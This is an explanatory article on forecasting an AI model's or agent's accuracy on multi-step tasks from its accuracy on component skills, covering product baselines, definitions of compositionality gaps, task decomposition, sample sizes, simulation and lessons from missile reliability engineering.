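# Predicting accuracy on composite tasks from accuracy on their component skills

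## What is being predicted, and from what

Engineers have long estimated how reliable a machine will be from the reliability of its parts. The same problem arises in testing artificial intelligence, especially language models. Testers can measure a model's accuracy on one skill at a time, such as adding a column of numbers, recalling a date, or translating a sentence. People then use the model for tasks that require several skills at once, usually in combinations that nobody has tested.

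There are too many combinations of skills to test them all. A list of 100 skills contains 4,950 different pairs and 161,700 different triples. At 50 questions per test, the single skills take 5,000 questions, the pairs 247,500 and the triples about eight million. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests a random sample of combinations instead. It picks a random set of skills from a list of 101 and one of 100 topics, then asks a model for a short text on the topic that shows every skill in the set. With so many possible sets, the model is unlikely to have met that exact mixture in its training text. A few hundred random draws give a reliable estimate of the average success over sets of a given size, but that average is a weak guide to any particular triple, because some skills may combine more easily than others. Someone who needs a particular triple usually has an accuracy figure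 for each skill alone, and the problem is to predict accuracy on the whole task from those figures.

### Components, composite tasks and chances

A *component* is one step, fact or skill that a larger task requires and that a tester can assess separately. A *composite task* requires several components, and the tester scores it as a whole.

The *probability of success* on a task is the long-run share of attempts that succeed. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines accuracy as the chance that a model answers a given question correctly. Other testers, such as Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024) in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, switch the randomness off, ask each question once and report the share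 that the model gets right. An accuracy of 0.90 can therefore describe a system that always gets the same nine questions in ten right, or one that has a 90% chance of getting any question right. Asking again helps only with the second system, because its errors vary from run to run.

Accuracy figures also differ in which questions they cover. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes in its report AI 800-3 (2026) between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the test itself, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. Someone forecasting performance on future work needs generalized accuracy but has a test score, and the two can differ if the test is small or unrepresentative.

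A *conditional probability* is the chance of one event, counted only over the cases in which another event happened. MacEwan University's *3.5 Conditional Probability and Independence* introduces the idea with a die. If the roll is below three, it must be 1 or 2, so the chance that it is even is one half, the same as without the condition. If the roll is below four, it could be 1, 2 or 3, and the chance that it is even drops to one third.

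OpenStax's *3.2 Independent and Mutually Exclusive Events* defines two events as *independent* if knowing that one occurred does not affect the chance of the other. On a roll of a fair die, "even" and "below three" are independent, while "even" and "below four" are dependent. The chance that two independent events both happen is the product of their separate chances, which is why independence matters when combining component scores.

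With an AI system, the events are successes on component skills. If a model does the arithmetic in foreign-language questions equally well whether or not it translated them correctly, success at translation and success at arithmetic are independent. They may not be independent, for example because a badly worded question can cause mistakes in both.

Papers on AI sometimes use "independent" more loosely. Zhang and colleagues count two mathematics problems as independent if they draw on separate concepts, such as one from algebra and one from geometry, and then expect the accuracy on both together to be the product of the separate accuracies. Separate concepts make statistical independence more plausible but don't guarantee it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, gave a model both problems in one prompt and capped the whole reply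 at 10,240 tokens (fragments of words). Under a shared cap, a long answer to the algebra problem can leave too little room for the geometry problem, even though the two share no mathematics.

### Chained, bundled and blended tasks

In a *chained* composite, the output of one step feeds the next. Alazraki, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AgentCoMa*, wrote questions that need common sense first and then arithmetic. In one, a garage contains one power drill, six hammers, three extension cords, one leaf blower and seven screwdrivers, and everything electrical goes into a weatherproof cabinet. To find how many items go into the cabinet, the solver has to pick out the electrical ones and then add them up, which gives five. Factual questions can also be chained. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, gave models the title of a book and asked for the year its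 author was born, so the author's name is the intermediate step. For *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas*, the author is John Boyne and the answer is 1971.

The order of the steps in a chain can change the result. In an example from *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), moving the first digit of 26647378 to the end gives 66473782, and then swapping each pair of neighbours gives 66747328. Swapping first and then moving the first digit gives 24637876. Strictly, "shift and swap" is therefore two composite tasks, and averaging accuracy over both orders can hide the fact that a model can do only one of them.

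Researchers can also build chains from unrelated problems. *R-Horizon* (2025) replaces a number in one mathematics problem with a rule that refers to the previous problem's answer. If the previous answer is 12 and the number was 30, the new text defines the number as the previous answer plus 18. The second problem's correct answer doesn't change, so the testers already know it, but a model that answers 11 to the first problem will use 29 instead of 30 in the second.

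A *bundled* composite puts separate problems together and requires every answer to be right in the same attempt. Zhang and colleagues built bundles by pasting two mathematics problems from different subjects into one prompt and asking for the answers in order. An error on one problem does not feed a false number into the other. A model that solves only the algebra problem in one run and only the geometry problem in the next has not solved the bundle in either.

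In a *blended* composite, one answer requires several skills at once. A reply to an angry customer must state the refund correctly and politely in a few lines. In an example from *Skill-Mix*, the model must write at most two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, a red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question) and a modus ponens (an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; hence Q"). There is no intermediate result to inspect, and space used for one skill leaves less for the others.

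Scoring is harder here too. For the sewing task, the simplified marking scheme gives a point for each skill and further points for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length. Composite accuracy then depends on how many points count as success. Chains have a smaller version of the same problem. Hosseini and colleagues, who chained pairs of school mathematics problems, counted a pair as solved only when both answers were right. Alazraki and colleagues checked only the final number, so a solver who chose the wrong items in the garage but still got five would pass.

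Many real tasks combine the three. A travel agent's assistant might look up a flight, use its arrival time to choose a train, fill in two unrelated forms, and then write a courteous email about all of it.

### Two different quantities called a gap

Papers on this subject report a "gap" between component skills and composite tasks, but the meaning of the term varies between papers. Two quantities matter most.

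The *compositionality gap* is the conditional probability that a system answers a composite question wrongly, given that it answers each component correctly when asked separately. Khandelwal and Pavlick use this measure and credit it to Press and colleagues, who applied it in 2022 to questions that join two known facts.

The *shortfall* is the *product baseline*, which is the product of the component accuracies, minus the measured composite accuracy. Hosseini and colleagues report the same comparison as a "reasoning gap" but subtract in the other direction, so when a model does worse than the baseline, their gap is negative and the shortfall is positive.

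An invented set of 100 questions shows how much the two can differ. Each question has two components. A tester asks the model about each component separately, then asks the whole question, and groups the results by which components the model got right separately.

| Components right when asked alone | Questions | Whole question right |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both | 70 | 56 |
| Only the first | 10 | 3 |
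| Only the second | 10 | 4 |
| Neither | 10 | 1 |
| All questions | 100 | 64 |

The compositionality gap uses only the top row. The model got both components right on 70 questions but failed the whole question on 14 of those, so the gap is 14 out of 70, or 20 percent. The model got each component right on 80 questions, so the product baseline is 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. The measured composite accuracy is also 0.64, so the shortfall is zero.

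The 14 failures don't show up in the shortfall because two effects exactly cancel them. The model's successes on the components are correlated, so it got both right on 70 questions rather than the 64 expected under independence. It also got 8 whole questions right despite missing at least one component when asked separately, perhaps by luck or because the longer question contained a useful hint. The table is invented, and these effects will rarely cancel exactly in real data.

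The opposite can also happen. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a model gets the first component right on 80, the second on 70, and both on only 50, and that it answers exactly those 50 whole questions correctly. Its compositionality gap is zero, because it never fails a question when it gets both components right. Its measured accuracy is still six percentage points below the product baseline (0.50 against 0.56), entirely because it gets both components right on 50 questions rather than the 56 expected if the two were independent.

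The product baseline needs only the average accuracy on each component, so a forecaster can calculate it for a combination that nobody has tried. The compositionality gap needs question-by-question results, including answers to the composite questions. Even a forecaster who knew that the gap would be 20 percent could not calculate composite accuracy from the component averages alone, because a model that scores 80 percent on each of two components might get both right on anywhere from 60 to 80 percent of questions.

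Some papers attach the same name, or nearly the same name, to other quantities:

- Alazraki and colleagues call the difference between the share of questions with both steps right and the composite accuracy the compositionality gap. In the table above, that is 70 minus 64, or six points. The "compositional integration gap" in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models* (2026) has the same form, with captions for images in place of questions.
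- Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Capabilities Fail to Compose*, a study of models that take sound as input, use the term for the plain drop from accuracy on a single skill to accuracy on the composite. In the table, that is 80 minus 64, or 16 points.
- Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Composition Collapse*, also describe the compositionality gap as a plain drop, and then measure something stricter. They ask for each fact in several wordings, ask each sub-question alone, and count failures on the whole only where the model passed both checks. Their worry is that one right answer may be a fluke.

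So the same invented model has a gap of 20 percent, zero, six points or 16 points, depending on the definition. The differences in points can also be negative, while a conditional share cannot. For example, the human crowd-workers in *AgentCoMa* did slightly better on the whole questions than on both steps alone. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long sequences of dependent software requests, contains chains that one model completed about twice as often as the product baseline predicts.

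### A running example: the invoice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to process invoices from suppliers. An AI agent is a system that carries out a job in several steps, using tools such as email and a database. Each invoice takes five steps. The company has tested each step alone, giving the agent the correct input each time, but it has never tested the whole job.

| Step | Accuracy alone |
|---|---:|
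| Read the email | 0.98 |
| Find the order | 0.95 |
| Compute the amount | 0.97 |
| Spot the rule that applies | 0.90 |
| Write the record | 0.99 |

Most steps in the job depend on earlier ones. The agent needs the details in the email to find the order, and the order to compute the amount. If the rule is, for example, that large payments require a second signature, the agent has to notice that the payment is large. The final record depends on all the earlier steps, and the company counts an invoice as processed only when all five steps are right.

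## Splitting a task into components and measuring each one

The figures in the invoice table depend on decisions the company made before it ran any tests. It listed the steps a correct run requires, chose how finely to divide them, wrote a test for each, and chose test conditions that may not have resembled the real job. The forecaster multiplies the results, so an error at any of these stages carries into the forecast.

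### Listing the steps

*Human reliability analysis* estimates how often people will make mistakes in places such as nuclear control rooms. Analysts break a job into steps with a *task analysis*. *Hierarchical Task Analysis* (Annett, 2003) describes a method that Annett and others developed in the 1960s to train operators in steel and petrochemical plants. The analyst starts from goals instead of actions, because people can reach the same goal in different ways. She then divides the main goal into subgoals and describes each one by the situation that calls for it, the action it requires, and the feedback that shows it has been reached.

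The goal of the invoice agent's second step is to find the order that matches the email. The cue is the details in the email, the action is a database search, and the feedback is a record with the same supplier and goods. The feedback is the most useful part for a tester because it can be used almost unchanged to mark the step.

Annett's analyst also writes down the *plan*, which is the rule for when to do each step. Some plans are fixed sequences, and others involve choices, such as "if the payment is large, get a second signature". A list of components tends to be incomplete where the plan involves a choice. An agent may apply the signature rule perfectly when asked about it, but fail to notice that an invoice is large. Asking "Does the two-signature rule apply here?" prompts the agent to check, so it doesn't test whether the agent would notice on its own. A better test gives the agent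 the whole invoice without mentioning any rule, and includes plenty of invoices to which no rule applies.

Carrying a result from one step to the next is also easy to leave out of the list. The agent might compute the right amount in step three and then copy a different figure from the email into the final record. The invoice is then wrong even though every listed step passes when tested alone. If the agent carries the amount forward correctly 95% of the time, leaving out that step makes the company forecast 0.80 instead of 0.76.

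Boring (2014), in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, a guide to task analysis from Idaho National Laboratory, recommends checking every subgoal against a list of error types, including omitted checks and information one person fails to pass to another. Boring adds decision errors, such as a sound decision based on missing information. He also warns that analysts who start from a written procedure find skipped steps more easily than extra ones. For example, an agent that records the same invoice twice has still completed every step in the procedure, so looking for skipped steps would not reveal the error.

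A capable model can draft the list, but it makes similar omissions. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* that some of their model-written lists for mathematics problems lacked a connecting step. A list can also be too rigid. Højmark et al. (2024) found in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* that estimating an agent's success from a series of milestones gave steadier results than running the whole task, but underestimated the success rate on many realistic tasks. They attribute this to the method's restrictive assumptions. For example, a list of milestones doesn't account for an agent that reaches the goal by another route.

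### How finely to divide

Annett's rule is to stop dividing a step once the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of failure is acceptable. So "read the email", at 0.98 accuracy, probably needs no further division, but "spot the rule that applies", at 0.90, probably does, especially if missing a rule can let a large payment go out without a second signature.

Small steps are easier to test because they usually have one right answer and a failure shows where the problem is. But more steps mean more accuracies to multiply. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) measures how finely a task is divided by the number of steps in each subtask, and notes that the finest division creates as many possible points of failure as there are steps. Its system divides the task this finely to catch and correct errors at each step, a benefit that a tester doesn't get from dividing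 a task only to measure it.

Small measurement errors compound when component accuracies are multiplied. If a job has 50 steps and the agent's measured accuracy on each is 99%, the predicted accuracy on the whole job is about 61%. If the true accuracy on each step is 98%, the prediction should be about 36%, which is two fifths lower. The same error of one percentage point would hardly matter on a single skill.

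This calculation assumes that all 50 figures are wrong in the same direction, which happens if the same step occurs 50 times or if every test is slightly too easy. Chance errors in 50 separately tested steps partly cancel. If 50 different steps each have a true accuracy of 0.99 and are each tested 100 times, each measured figure is typically off by about one point, but the product by only about four. A shared bias therefore does much more damage than sampling noise, and running more tests does not remove it.

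Splitting a task into components can also leave out the work of combining their results. Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, studied cases that each required five decisions about VAT, a sales tax. The last decision, whether the customer instead of the supplier must account for the tax, depended on the other four. Santos gave all five decisions to one worker (a model with its own instructions and tools) or divided them among two, three or five. Over 40 invented cases, each run five times, accuracy was 0.72 with one worker, 0.83 with two or three, and 0.77 with five.

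With five workers, 39 of the 46 wrong runs first went wrong at the last decision, where one worker had to reconcile everyone else's output. With one worker, 33 of 56 did. The study is small, and none of its main comparisons stayed significant after Santos corrected for multiple comparisons, so the best number of workers remains unsettled. Santos also divided the work itself, whereas a tester who splits a task into components divides only the measurement and leaves the agent unchanged. But an agent doing the whole task still has to combine the pieces, and leaving that step off the component list amounts to assuming it never fails.

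In human reliability analysis, estimates can depend on how finely a task is divided. Boring describes a European benchmark exercise, the Ispra study, in which several teams estimated the chance of the same human failure. Teams that divided the task more finely got lower chances of error, which the study described as unrealistically low. Boring attributes the low estimates to these teams not properly accounting for dependence between the smaller steps. Much of the disagreement disappeared once every team used the same division.

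The direction of the error depends on how the steps combine. If an accident happens only when three people all miss a warning, and each misses it one time in ten, multiplying gives an accident rate of one in a thousand. That is too optimistic if all three are looking at the same badly designed screen, because they will tend to miss the warning together. In the invoice job, any single failure spoils the result, so ignoring this kind of dependence makes the forecast too pessimistic.

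A reasonable compromise is to split the task wherever it produces an intermediate result that someone can mark right or wrong, and to keep decisions that depend heavily on each other in one component.

### Matching the conditions of the whole job

A component test should match the conditions of the real job, with the same prompt format, the same tools and error messages, and about as much earlier text in context as the agent would have by that step. The token budget should match too. If an agent has 10,000 tokens for all five invoice steps, a test that allows 10,000 for each step is easier than the real job.

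Overall accuracy also depends on the mix of tasks. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If the harder task makes up three quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 35%. A test with equal numbers of each would give the same agent 50%.

Testers usually start each component test from a clean state with correct input, but a real run may have gone wrong and partly recovered before it reaches that step. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a system that lets a language model edit code. With GPT-4, attempts at an edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder edits probably account for some of the difference, since they are more likely to fail the first time. For a step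 that tends to come after a failure, 90.5% would be too high an estimate.

In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) examine the same assumption in safety testing, where evaluators start an agent at prepared points in a dangerous task to see whether it can continue. Their mathematical guarantees hold only if the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones. They note that the tests don't check this. Evaluators can come closer to checking it by recording complete runs, stopping them just before the step in question, and testing the agent from there.

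Even careful matching may not be enough, because a model can behave differently when a step is part of a larger task. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) asked eight models available in early 2025 to estimate a block's height from noisy measurements, with no limit on how many they took. Every model took fewer measurements when the estimate was the first step in building a tower than when it was the whole task, and the length of the preceding text didn't explain the difference. The effect varied by step, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet carried out a building plan about as well within a larger task as on its own. These models are now old, but the experiment is easy to repeat on newer ones.

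### How many tests

An agent can pass every test of a skill and still sometimes fail at it. By the *rule of three*, if something never happens in n independent tries, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) uses this rule to decide when a model cannot solve a problem. After no successes in 128 attempts, the true success rate is probably below 2.3%. Similarly, an agent that passes 100 of 100 tests could still fail 3% of the time, and at an accuracy of 0.97 it would complete 20 such steps only about 54% of the time.

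| Tests passed with no failures | Accuracy could be as low as | Over 20 uses of the step |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.94 |

These figures hold only if the tests are independent. Suppose the company tests email reading with 10 emails and runs each one 10 times. If repeated runs of an email always give the same result, 100 passes provide only as much evidence as 10, and the agent's accuracy on new emails could be as low as 0.74. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that analysts often overlook this nesting of runs within questions and questions within subjects, and so overestimate or underestimate what a model can do.

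When the agent does fail sometimes, a forecaster can work out roughly how many tests a target precision needs. Let p be the accuracy on one step, m the number of times the job uses that step, and P the product, which is p multiplied by itself m times. To know P to within plus or minus w, with 95% confidence, the number of tests is about

(1.96 × m × P / w)² × (1 − p) / p.

Suppose a job uses a step 50 times and the step's accuracy is 0.99. Estimating the product of the 50 step accuracies to within 0.10 takes about 3,550 tests of the step. Running the complete job gives the same precision after about 92 runs, or 4,600 steps if every run continues to the end. Testing the step separately therefore saves little effort for one job, and the product equals the job's accuracy only if the steps are independent, an assumption complete runs don't need. Separate testing saves more effort when the same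 step results are used to forecast many jobs.

### Carrying the uncertainty through by simulation

A task with several different steps needs a range that reflects the uncertainty about all of them. Simulation is a simple way to get one, but it requires a description of how uncertain each accuracy is. The usual choice is the *beta distribution*, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 that narrows as evidence accumulates. Bijl (2024) uses it in *Tracking Student Skills Real-Time Through a Continuous-Variable Dynamic Bayesian Network*. A student with 2 right answers out of 3 and a student with 29 out of 48 both have an estimated success rate of 0.60, but the second student's curve is much narrower.

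Suppose the company tested each invoice step 100 times and got the accuracies in the table. The simulation draws one plausible accuracy for each step from that step's curve, multiplies the five together, and records the product. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the products run from about 0.69 to 0.84. With 1,000 tests per step and the same accuracies, the range narrows to about 0.78 to 0.82. Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from the rule-spotting step, so extra tests are most useful there.

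If a job uses the same step 20 times, the simulation should draw one accuracy and apply it to all 20 uses, because the step has only one true accuracy. Drawing a new value for each use lets high and low draws cancel. If the step passed 100 of 100 tests, the product of the 20 accuracies falls below about 0.55 in one simulation run in twenty. With a new draw for each use, that 5th percentile rises to about 0.76, which is falsely reassuring.

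The starting assumption also affects the estimate. Bijl starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which has the same effect on the average as adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each step's record. This does little harm with five steps. With 20 different steps that each passed all 100 tests, it adds 20 imaginary failures, and the simulated products centre on 0.82. A direct calculation suggests that the true product is probably above 0.97, because if it were 0.97, the chance of passing all 2,000 tests would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace the problem of finding confidence limits for products back to a 1957 paper by Buehler. For long lists of nearly perfect steps, the methods developed for that problem are safer than a simulation with a flat starting assumption.

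Simulation also works when a step produces a measurement instead of a pass or a fail. Everitt and colleagues recorded the errors in each model's height estimates when given only that task. They then drew from these errors, added them to the true heights of a new set of blocks, and picked the two that looked tallest. They repeated this 10,000 times to predict how tall a tower the model should have been able to build if it measured as carefully as it did when estimating was its only task.

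These ranges cover only the uncertainty from running a limited number of tests. They don't account for a missing step, a test that is easier than the real job, or dependence between the steps.

### Scoring faults

Automatic graders sometimes reject right answers, as Wang and colleagues found when they audited their own. The invoice agent might find the right order but write "PO-0417" where the answer key has "417". If a grader wrongly rejects 3% of right answers, a perfect agent scores 0.97 on each of five steps, and the product baseline is 0.86. The same agent scores 0.97 on the composite, which is graded only once, so grader error alone makes the composite appear to beat its baseline by 11 points. The tester can estimate the rejection rate by reading a sample of rejected answers by hand. If the grader never accepts wrong answers, the tester can then correct a score by dividing it by the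 share of right answers that the grader accepts. At a 3% rejection rate, a measured 0.95 becomes about 0.98.

Leaked questions can inflate component scores. A model may have seen a component test in its training text, particularly if the test is public, and remember the answers. If it remembers 30 of 100 questions and gets 85% of the other 70 right, it scores about 90%, but its accuracy on new questions will be 85%. Memory helps less on composite tasks, which usually contain new names and amounts. Rewriting the component questions with new details and comparing the two scores gives a rough estimate of the inflation.

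The third fault is to count a component as solved if the model gets it right at least once in several tries. Wang and colleagues do this with eight tries for each intermediate step. This is a reasonable way to find out whether a model can do something at all, but a poor guide to how often it will succeed on a single try. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) calculates that a task an agent solves in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of staying unsolved through eight runs. A component with an accuracy of 0.10 therefore has a 57% chance of counting as solved.

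The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two models. On the full problems that Wang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V3.1 was right in 28.4% of its attempts and solved 40.4% of the problems at least once in eight tries. The model gpt-oss-20b was right in 25.7% of its attempts but solved 45.5% of the problems at least once. The two kinds of score differ far more when component scores are multiplied. Five components with a single-try accuracy of 0.50 would each be solved at least once in eight tries more than 99% of the time, and the product of those rates is 0.98. A job that allows one try at each step would succeed about 3% of the time.

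## Multiplying the component accuracies

The simplest forecast for the invoice agent is the product of its five step accuracies:

0.98 × 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.805

The company should therefore expect the agent to process about four in five invoices correctly, even though it gets each step right at least nine times in ten.

### From conditional probabilities to a product

Given 1,000 invoices, the agent would read 980 of the emails correctly. It would then find the right order for 931 of those (95%), compute the right amount for 903 of the 931 (97%), spot the rule on 813 of the 903 (90%), and write a correct record for about 805 of the 813 (99%).

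Each percentage applies only to the invoices that are still correct at that point, so the exact rule uses conditional probabilities:

P(all steps right) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds however the steps depend on one another. But the company doesn't know these conditional probabilities, because it measured each step over all its test invoices, including those on which the agent would have got an earlier step wrong. If the steps are independent, each conditional probability equals the step's measured accuracy, and the chain rule becomes the product of the measured accuracies.

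If all N steps have the same accuracy p, the product is p^N. Each additional step lowers the product by the same fraction, so the product decays exponentially with N.

| Steps | Each step 0.90 | Each step 0.99 | Each step 0.999 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 400 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

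The product falls to one half after about 7 steps at an accuracy of 0.90 per step, 69 steps at 0.99, and 693 steps at 0.999. An agent whose steps are each ten times less likely to fail can take about ten times as many steps with the same overall success rate.

An agent that fails one step in 100 gets through 100 steps without failing only 37% of the time. Equipment with a constant failure rate has the same 37% chance of running for its average time between failures without failing, according to the US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998). Zhang and colleagues propose an "accuracy law" for reasoning models with the same exponential decline, in which accuracy falls as the number of elementary steps in a question grows.

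### The rule's origin in rocketry

Rocket engineers developed the product rule during the Second World War, but accounts differ on who derived it. In *A brief history of reliability*, Høyland and Rausand (1994) write that the first ten German V-1 missiles all failed despite their high-quality parts, and that Robert Lusser, a mathematician brought in as a consultant, then derived the rule. Engineers still call it "Lusser's law". The Department of Defense handbook traces the rule to a theory by Eric Pieruschka about sets of identical parts. Jones (2015), in *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, also thinks Lusser built on earlier V-1 work by someone else.

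A part can seem excellent on its own and still be far too unreliable for a large system. Carhart (1952), in *Reliability in Guided Missile Systems*, calculated that a missile with 300 parts, each 99% reliable, would work only 5% of the time. He also calculated that for a missile to fail on no more than 5% of flights, each part can fail on only about 1% if there are five major parts, or about 0.1% if there are 50.

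Errors in the component figures also grow when the figures are multiplied. Jones reports that Lusser used reliability calculations to predict that the Apollo programme would fail to reach the Moon, but Apollo 11 landed on the first attempt. The estimates of Apollo's chances were too low because they used pessimistic failure rates for the parts.

NASA responded by relying less on numerical reliability analysis and based early assessments of the space shuttle on expert judgement, which didn't work well either. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers. NASA then adopted probabilistic risk analysis for the shuttle.

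### What the product assumes

Høyland and Rausand note that the rule holds only under special assumptions. There are four, and an AI agent can break any of them.

The first assumption is that the job needs every step. Engineers call a system that works only if every part works a series system. Many jobs need some steps only some of the time. If a share q of jobs needs a step with accuracy p, Bijl's formula multiplies by 1 − q(1 − p) for that step instead of p. Suppose only 30% of invoices involve a special rule, and the agent's 0.90 is its accuracy on those invoices. The step then contributes 0.97 instead of 0.90, and the forecast for the whole job rises from 0.805 to 0.867.

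The product also assumes that failed steps are never corrected. Carhart contrasts a missile, where almost any failed part ruins the flight, with a piloted aircraft, which has standby equipment and a copilot. An agent that notices it has opened the wrong order and searches again is more like the aircraft, so the product will underestimate its success rate.

A third assumption is that each component is as reliable inside the whole as it was in its own test. Seldon and Pertschuk (1954), in *The Experimental Determination of Guided Missile Reliability*, thought this assumption would not work for missiles. A flight exposes a missile to many stresses at once, and they saw no practical way to reproduce that combination in a laboratory. They recommended counting successful flights instead.

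The German V-2 rocket shows how much conditions matter. According to Carhart, about 75% of V-2s worked in combat, but only 32 of the 68 (47%) that Americans fired after the war did. The V-2 had about 30,000 parts. If all of them were essential and independent, the combat figure would imply that each part failed about once in 100,000 flights, and the American figure about once in 40,000. Although the design was the same, part reliabilities taken from the combat record would have predicted the American tests badly.

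Published failure rates can be similarly misleading, because whoever collected them may have used the parts differently. In *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*, Peter, Das and Pecht (2015) use case studies to show how weaknesses in a standard US method for predicting electronic reliability affect its forecasts. A model's published benchmark score may likewise differ from its accuracy on one step of a job, because the conditions may differ.

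The last assumption is that components fail independently. The Department of Defense handbook describes this as reasonable for most practical purposes, but PTC's *Product Rule*, a help page from a software company, gives a counterexample. Two equally strong parts exposed to the same shock will probably break together. If they always fail together and each works 90% of the time, the pair also works 90% of the time, not the 81% that multiplying predicts. Similarly, a blurred invoice could make an agent fail both to find the order and to calculate the amount correctly. Human reliability analysts have formulas for adjusting forecasts when failures are linked.

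### Limits that hold under any dependence

If each step is as accurate within the composite task as it is on its own, a forecaster can set upper and lower limits on the composite accuracy without knowing how the steps depend on one another.

In the invoice example, the five steps fail on 2%, 5%, 3%, 10% and 1% of invoices. In the worst case, no two failures fall on the same invoice, so 21% of invoices go wrong and the composite accuracy is 0.79. In the best case, all the other failures fall on invoices where the agent also misses the rule, so only 10% go wrong and the composite accuracy is 0.90.

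In general, composite accuracy is at most the accuracy of the weakest component. It is at least the sum of the N component accuracies minus (N − 1), or zero if that is negative. Carhart also uses the upper limit, which is the familiar idea that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link.

The product of 0.805 is much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one. Dependence could lower the result by at most 1.5 percentage points, but could raise it by almost 10. This is typical of short jobs with accurate steps, because failures are rare and seldom coincide even when the steps are independent. On longer jobs the limits become less useful:

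| Steps, each with accuracy 0.99 | Lower limit | Product | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.818 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |

If composite accuracy is below the lower limit, dependence can't explain it. At least one component must have become less accurate inside the whole job, assuming the list of steps is complete and the tests used the same kinds of invoices and the same marking. The company could then look for a cause such as a crowded prompt or a token budget that runs out.

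The company has to allow for chance before drawing this conclusion. Suppose the agent processes 140 of 200 invoices correctly, an accuracy of 0.70, which is nine points below the limit. If the company tested each step only 100 times, its estimate of the limit is uncertain, and the difference has a standard error (its typical size from chance alone) of about 5.5 points. Chance could plausibly explain the result. With 1,000 tests of each step, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

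A result above 0.90 means that the agent can recover from some errors or doesn't need every step, that some steps are easier in the full job, or that the marking gives credit to runs with mistakes.

### When some items are harder than others

Multiplying average accuracies can also be misleading. Suppose a task has two components, and half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model's accuracy on each component is 1.0 for easy questions and 0.6 for hard ones. Its average on each component is 0.80, so the product baseline is 0.64.

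The model gets all the easy questions right. On the hard ones, it gets both components right 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, if getting one right is independent of getting the other right on any given question. The true composite accuracy is the average of 1.0 and 0.36, or 0.68.

The chain rule gives the same answer. Of the questions on which the model gets the first component right, 62.5% are easy, because it gets the first component wrong more often on hard questions. This easier mixture raises its accuracy on the second component to 0.85, and 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68.

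This effect grows with the number of components. With five components, the true accuracy is 0.54 and the product of the averages is 0.33; with ten, they are 0.50 and 0.11. The true accuracy levels off near one half because the model always succeeds on the easy half of the questions, while the product keeps falling towards zero. If accuracy falls more slowly than exponentially, the mix of easy and hard questions may therefore be the only reason.

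The error can go the other way if questions that are easy on one component tend to be hard on the other. If half the questions have accuracies of 1.0 and 0.6 on the two components, and the other half have 0.6 and 1.0, each component still averages 0.80. But the true composite accuracy is 0.60, below the baseline of 0.64.

The remedy is to multiply within each level of difficulty and then average the results, weighting each level by its share of the real work. For example, the company could calculate separate products for typed and scanned invoices. Multiplying question by question requires many runs of each question. If a job uses the same skill twice and the true accuracy on a question is 0.6, the correct product is 0.36. Squaring an accuracy estimated from five runs gives 0.41 on average, because overestimates raise the square more than equal underestimates lower it.

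### Product models of human test-takers

Psychologists face the same problem when they test people, since one question can require several mental steps and people differ in how good they are at each. Whitely, who later published as Embretson, addressed it in *Multicomponent latent trait models for ability tests* (1980) with a model that multiplies the chances of success on the components. A latent trait is an ability that a tester can't observe directly and estimates from someone's answers.

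In the model's basic form, the chance that a person succeeds on one component depends on the difference between the person's ability at it and its difficulty in that question:

P(component right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.718. If the ability equals the difficulty, the chance of success is 0.50, and if the ability is one unit higher, the chance is 0.73. A question with one component of each kind has a predicted success rate of 0.50 × 0.73, or about 0.37. Calculating this separately for each person and question avoids the error that comes from multiplying averages.

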